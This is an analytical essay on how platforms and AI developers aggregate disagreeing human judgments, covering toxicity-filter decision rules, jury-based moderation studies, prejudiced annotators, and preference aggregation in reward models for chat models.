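A platform's filter may predict that 29% of users would call a comment toxic, but it still has to keep the comment or remove it. Any rule for this gives some people's judgments more influence than others'. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) classes even unequal weighting as weak perspectivism, because it still produces a single label. Gordon and colleagues argue that developers should choose openly whose judgments count, because otherwise the largest group in the data decides by default.

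### One comment under six rules

Goyal and colleagues' African American and control raters split completely over a comment complaining that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was Black and the victims white. Ten raters are too few to estimate how whole groups would respond, so suppose a model predicts that 90% of Black users and 20% of other users would call it toxic. If 13% of the platform's users are Black, the rules give these results:

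| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all users | 0.13 × 90% + 0.87 × 20% = 29% | Keep |
| Only the targeted group counts | 90% | Remove |
| Jury with 4 of 12 seats for Black users | (4 × 90% + 8 × 20%) / 12 = 43% | Keep |
| Jury with 6 of 12 seats for Black users | (6 × 90% + 6 × 20%) / 12 = 55% | Remove |
| Policy against slurs and threats | The comment contains neither | Keep |
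| Policy against linking a race to crime | The comment insinuates a link | Probably remove |
| Different answer for each user | Hide it from those likely to object | 29% don't see it |
| Refer to a person if the prediction is 25% to 75% | 29% | Depends on the person |

Majority rule treats users equally and leaves the fewest people disagreeing with the decision. It also prevents a small group from removing everything it dislikes. But *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that it ignores how much each person knows and has at stake. A user who sees nothing wrong with the comment loses little if it is removed, while a Black user may lose more if it stays.

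Cabitza and colleagues suggest requiring a clearer majority, from at least 12 raters when there are two possible labels. With 12 raters, a 10 to 2 split is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04), but a 9 to 3 split could be (p = 0.15). This is a good way to find the posts on which people broadly agree, but the platform still needs another rule for the rest.

Members of the targeted group may recognize an insinuation that others miss, and they bear the harm. Both are reasons to give their judgments more weight. Doing so can also make a filter more lenient, since it would keep a friendly post in African American English that most outsiders find offensive. For the news comment, each Black user's judgment would have to count about five times as much as anyone else's to change the result. The platform also has to identify the target correctly, which the 2023 system that automated this step often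 failed to do.

A jury's composition shows how much weight each group gets, so people can argue about it. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary news platform whose members reserve four of 12 seats for the group that a news category concerns. That jury would keep this comment, while one with six reserved seats would remove it, so people who argue about the composition are also arguing about the result. The result also depends on chance, since a single jury with six Black members would have a majority for removal 52% of the time, a majority for keeping the comment 17% of the time, and a tie otherwise. Jury Learning reduces the effect of chance by simulating many juries.

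Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing a jury's composition and letting the people affected challenge it. They also warn that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position on its own policy and to escape blame for what it removes.

Under a written policy, users can find out in advance what the platform forbids and cite the rule when they appeal. Decisions then depend on the policy's wording and on how the platform asks people to apply it. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which some people judged whether an item had certain features, such as whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a rule against those features, such as a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to find a violation than to find the features. A platform that asks annotators only whether a comment links race to crime, and removes it if they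 say yes, may therefore remove comments that the same annotators would have allowed.

A policy also doesn't end disagreement about what its words mean. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) found that guidelines and examples were not enough to settle annotators' differences over anti-autistic language. Group discussions helped the annotators understand one another's reasoning, and they then proposed simpler labels. Such discussions are probably most useful before a platform finalizes its policy.

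Varying the answer by user spares people what they don't want to see without imposing their judgment on everyone else. This works well for swearing but less well for the news comment, because 71% of users would still see it, and it could affect how they treat Black people. The platform would also need to predict each user's judgments well, which it can rarely do from demographics alone. Fleisig and colleagues add that personalization can do harm, for instance by supporting misinformation that a user already believes. A platform that personalizes still has to decide which posts everyone should be protected from.

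A human moderator can read the rest of the conversation and explain the decision. But if moderators share the views of their groups, a Black moderator would remove this comment 90% of the time and any other moderator 20% of the time. Referral therefore needs either a panel or one of the other rules to guide the moderator. It also takes a lot of staff time. If a platform receives a million posts a day and refers 5% of them, spending one minute on each would fill about 104 eight-hour shifts a day.

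Before choosing a rule, a platform can check how often the rules give different answers on its own posts. If the answer changes for only 2% of posts, the platform can concentrate its human reviews on those. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers report a model's performance under majority vote, soft labels and individual labels.

### The juries that moderators chose

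Gordon and colleagues asked 18 content moderators, most of them on the chat platform Discord, what juries they would choose. The moderators read sample comments from an imaginary platform and filled 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and left out two because those moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone" instead of people who describe themselves that way.

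The annotators in the original dataset were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white people (about 75%, or nine of the 12 seats) and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten had prioritized groups targeted in the sample comments.

The form may have encouraged this. It listed seven options for race, only one of which was "White", so a moderator who divided the seats equally would produce a jury that was 86% non-white. A form that asked what percentage of jurors should be white, or that showed the makeup of the platform's users, might have led to different juries. The study is good evidence that these moderators did not want the dataset's composition, but weaker evidence of what they wanted instead.

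Gordon and colleagues then used Jury Learning to predict each jury's verdicts and compared them with a standard classifier's decisions. On average, 13.6% of decisions changed between "toxic" and "not toxic", with a standard deviation of 4.1 points across the juries. The 95% confidence interval for moderators like these is roughly 11% to 16%. But the moderators were not a random sample. All were under 35, and 12 of the 18 were white.

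Some of the 13.6% comes from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors. The comparison changed both at once, and Jury Learning was already more accurate than the standard classifier at predicting the average rating given by a comment's annotators. It would therefore have changed some decisions even with a jury that matched the makeup of the dataset's annotators. Running Jury Learning with such a jury and counting the changed decisions would separate the two effects.

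Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose decisions changed, compared with 37.2% on the others. Gordon and colleagues take this as a sign that juries matter most where people disagree. But divisive comments also tend to have average ratings close to the cut-off, where any change of model could reverse a decision.

The study also can't show whether the new decisions were better. The verdicts were predictions, the platform was hypothetical, and nobody the decisions would affect judged them. The 13.6% figure includes changes in both directions, so it doesn't confirm that juries would call more comments toxic, as six moderators expected. In a more informative trial, members of a real community would compare the two systems' decisions where they differed, without knowing which system had made each one, and say which they preferred.

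### Are prejudiced labels a perspective too?

People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. If differing labels can all be valid, a perspectivist seems to have no grounds for excluding these ratings. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racist jurors therefore produces a racist model.

Cabitza and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They want to give a voice to people who hold minority views, and they list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. They also suggest weighting votes by annotators' confidence or accuracy. Suppose four of ten annotators call an anti-Black post harmless because they agree with it. Weighting by confidence would give those four more influence if they are sure of themselves. Cabitza and colleagues propose measuring accuracy by, for example, comparing each annotator's judgments with the majority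 of the others'. That would reduce the influence of the four. But if six of the ten agreed with the post, the same rule would reduce the influence of the four who objected to it. Another way to measure accuracy is a preliminary test, but whoever writes the answer key must first decide which posts are offensive.

Fleisig and colleagues explain why no statistical rule of this kind can work. "Bias" can mean distance from the average label or prejudice against a group. An annotator far from the average may belong to the targeted group and understand the post better than the others do, in which case the average reflects prejudice.

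They recommend that dataset builders state in advance which disagreements are acceptable. Annotators might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Builders should also choose openly between a "democratic" approach, in which everyone's view counts, and an "expert-driven" one, in which lived experience can count as expertise. Setting limits in advance lets a builder exclude prejudiced labels, for example by ruling out approval of racial inferiority, but the builder has to know that this view is wrong before writing the rule. Other people can see and contest a stated rule more easily than one hidden in an average.

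The same difficulty affects control questions, which Fleisig and colleagues mention as a way to check quality without penalizing dissent. Builders choose examples on which they think nobody could reasonably disagree. A question about a soup recipe will catch careless annotators but not prejudiced ones. A question about a racist insult will catch both, but only because the builder has decided that it is unreasonable to find the insult harmless.

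Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. An annotator may report a reaction honestly, and the label may still be weak evidence about the text. This is the most useful of the three replies because it removes the apparent conflict. A dataset can correctly record that some people find a racist post harmless without implying that the post is harmless. Valette also complains that perspectivism makes discrimination measurable instead of fighting it. This fairly describes disaggregated labels, though fighting discrimination may require measuring it.

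Valette's proposals don't include a rule for excluding labels either. Valette wants researchers to spend less effort on labelling isolated fragments and more on building and analysing collections of whole texts. One suggestion is to gather all the tweets of someone identified as a habitual hater, including those without hateful words, but somebody must first decide who is a habitual hater. Valette's stronger criticism is that annotation is often repetitive and badly paid. A label that looks like a perspective may therefore come from exhaustion, and keeping every label doesn't improve those working conditions.

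None of the three replies gives a way to exclude labels without first deciding which ones are wrong. A consistency test comes closer, because it doesn't require a correct label for any single post. A builder could show annotators the same insult aimed at different groups and give less weight to those who object only when it targets their own group. But this assumes that the insult is equally bad whichever group it targets. Many people believe an insult is worse when its target has a history of persecution, and they would fail the test for a reason unrelated to prejudice.

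Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations of annotator models report differences between groups without defining a fair result, and they recommend adapting formal criteria such as statistical parity. Applying any such criterion still requires deciding which groups deserve equal treatment, because people who approve of racist posts are also a group whose judgments a model can predict well or badly.

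A builder can avoid part of the difficulty by deciding separately whether to keep a label and whether to count it. Researchers who study prejudice need the labels of prejudiced annotators. A filter meant to predict whether Black users would feel attacked doesn't need to count the judgments of people who dislike Black users, because those judgments answer a different question. Deciding what the filter is for is still a moral choice, but the builder makes it once instead of judging each annotator. This works less well when the purpose is to enforce a community's own norms. Fleisig and colleagues say that all members' views matter there, and some members may be prejudiced. Since no method of counting labels will limit what the majority can decide, a community that wants to protect a minority has to set that limit some other way.

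### Preference ratings for chat models

Developers face the same choice when they train chat models. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts which ones raters will prefer. Developers then train the chat model to produce high-scoring replies. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) objects that this process reduces different perspectives to a single training signal, with no record of who held which view or why.

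A standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose a user tells a joke about religion. Reply A jokes along, reply B objects, and reply C politely changes the subject. Two equally large groups of raters would score them as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups together |
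|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A (joke along) | 1 | −1 | |
| Score for B (object) | −1 | 1 | |
| Score for C (change the subject) | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Share preferring A to B | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Share preferring C to A | 31% | 77% | 54% |
| Share preferring C to B | 77% | 31% | 54% |

A single reward model trained on all the comparisons gives A and B the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent between them. It scores C about 0.16 higher, so a chat model trained to maximize the score learns to change the subject. Nobody decided on this compromise, which may be reasonable but is neither group's first choice.

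The result also depends on who the raters are. If two thirds of them come from group 1, 63% of raters prefer A to B and 54% prefer A to C. A then has the highest score, so full optimization would give it to every user, even though its lead over C is small and group 2 likes it least.

The annotator models described earlier can preserve the disagreement. If the reward model receives a vector for the rater along with the reply, it can learn that A scores 1 with some people and −1 with others. This requires rater IDs and enough comparisons from each person. The developer must then choose how to combine the scores. With two thirds of raters in group 1, A has the higher average (0.33, against 0.2 for C), but C has the higher minimum group score (0.2, against −1 for A).

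Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to protect minorities by choosing the reply whose lowest group score is highest. They determine only the differences between scores within each group. Adding 5 to all of group 2's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but group 1 would then have the lower score for all three replies, so the rule would select A, group 1's favourite, instead of C. A developer has to decide what counts as an equally good or bad result for different people, because pairwise data can't establish this.

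Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study which found that ratings on a scale and choices between pairs capture related but distinct judgments, so some of the disagreement in preference data may depend on which format is used. They also cite mixed findings from 2026 on using language models to predict disagreement. Simple step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human preferences, but long reasoning mostly helped a model settle on its final answer, without bringing its probabilities closer to the spread of human labels.

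Chat models have an advantage over filters because they aren't limited to two answers. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, one rater wants a reply that doesn't discriminate and another wants a short one. They may disagree about a particular pair of replies, but a short reply that doesn't discriminate would satisfy both. In the joke example, a reply that scored 0.8 with each group would beat A, B and C on both the average and the worst score. Developers would never find such a reply by comparing only A, B and C, so they need to ask raters why they chose as they did, or let them write the reply they would have preferred.
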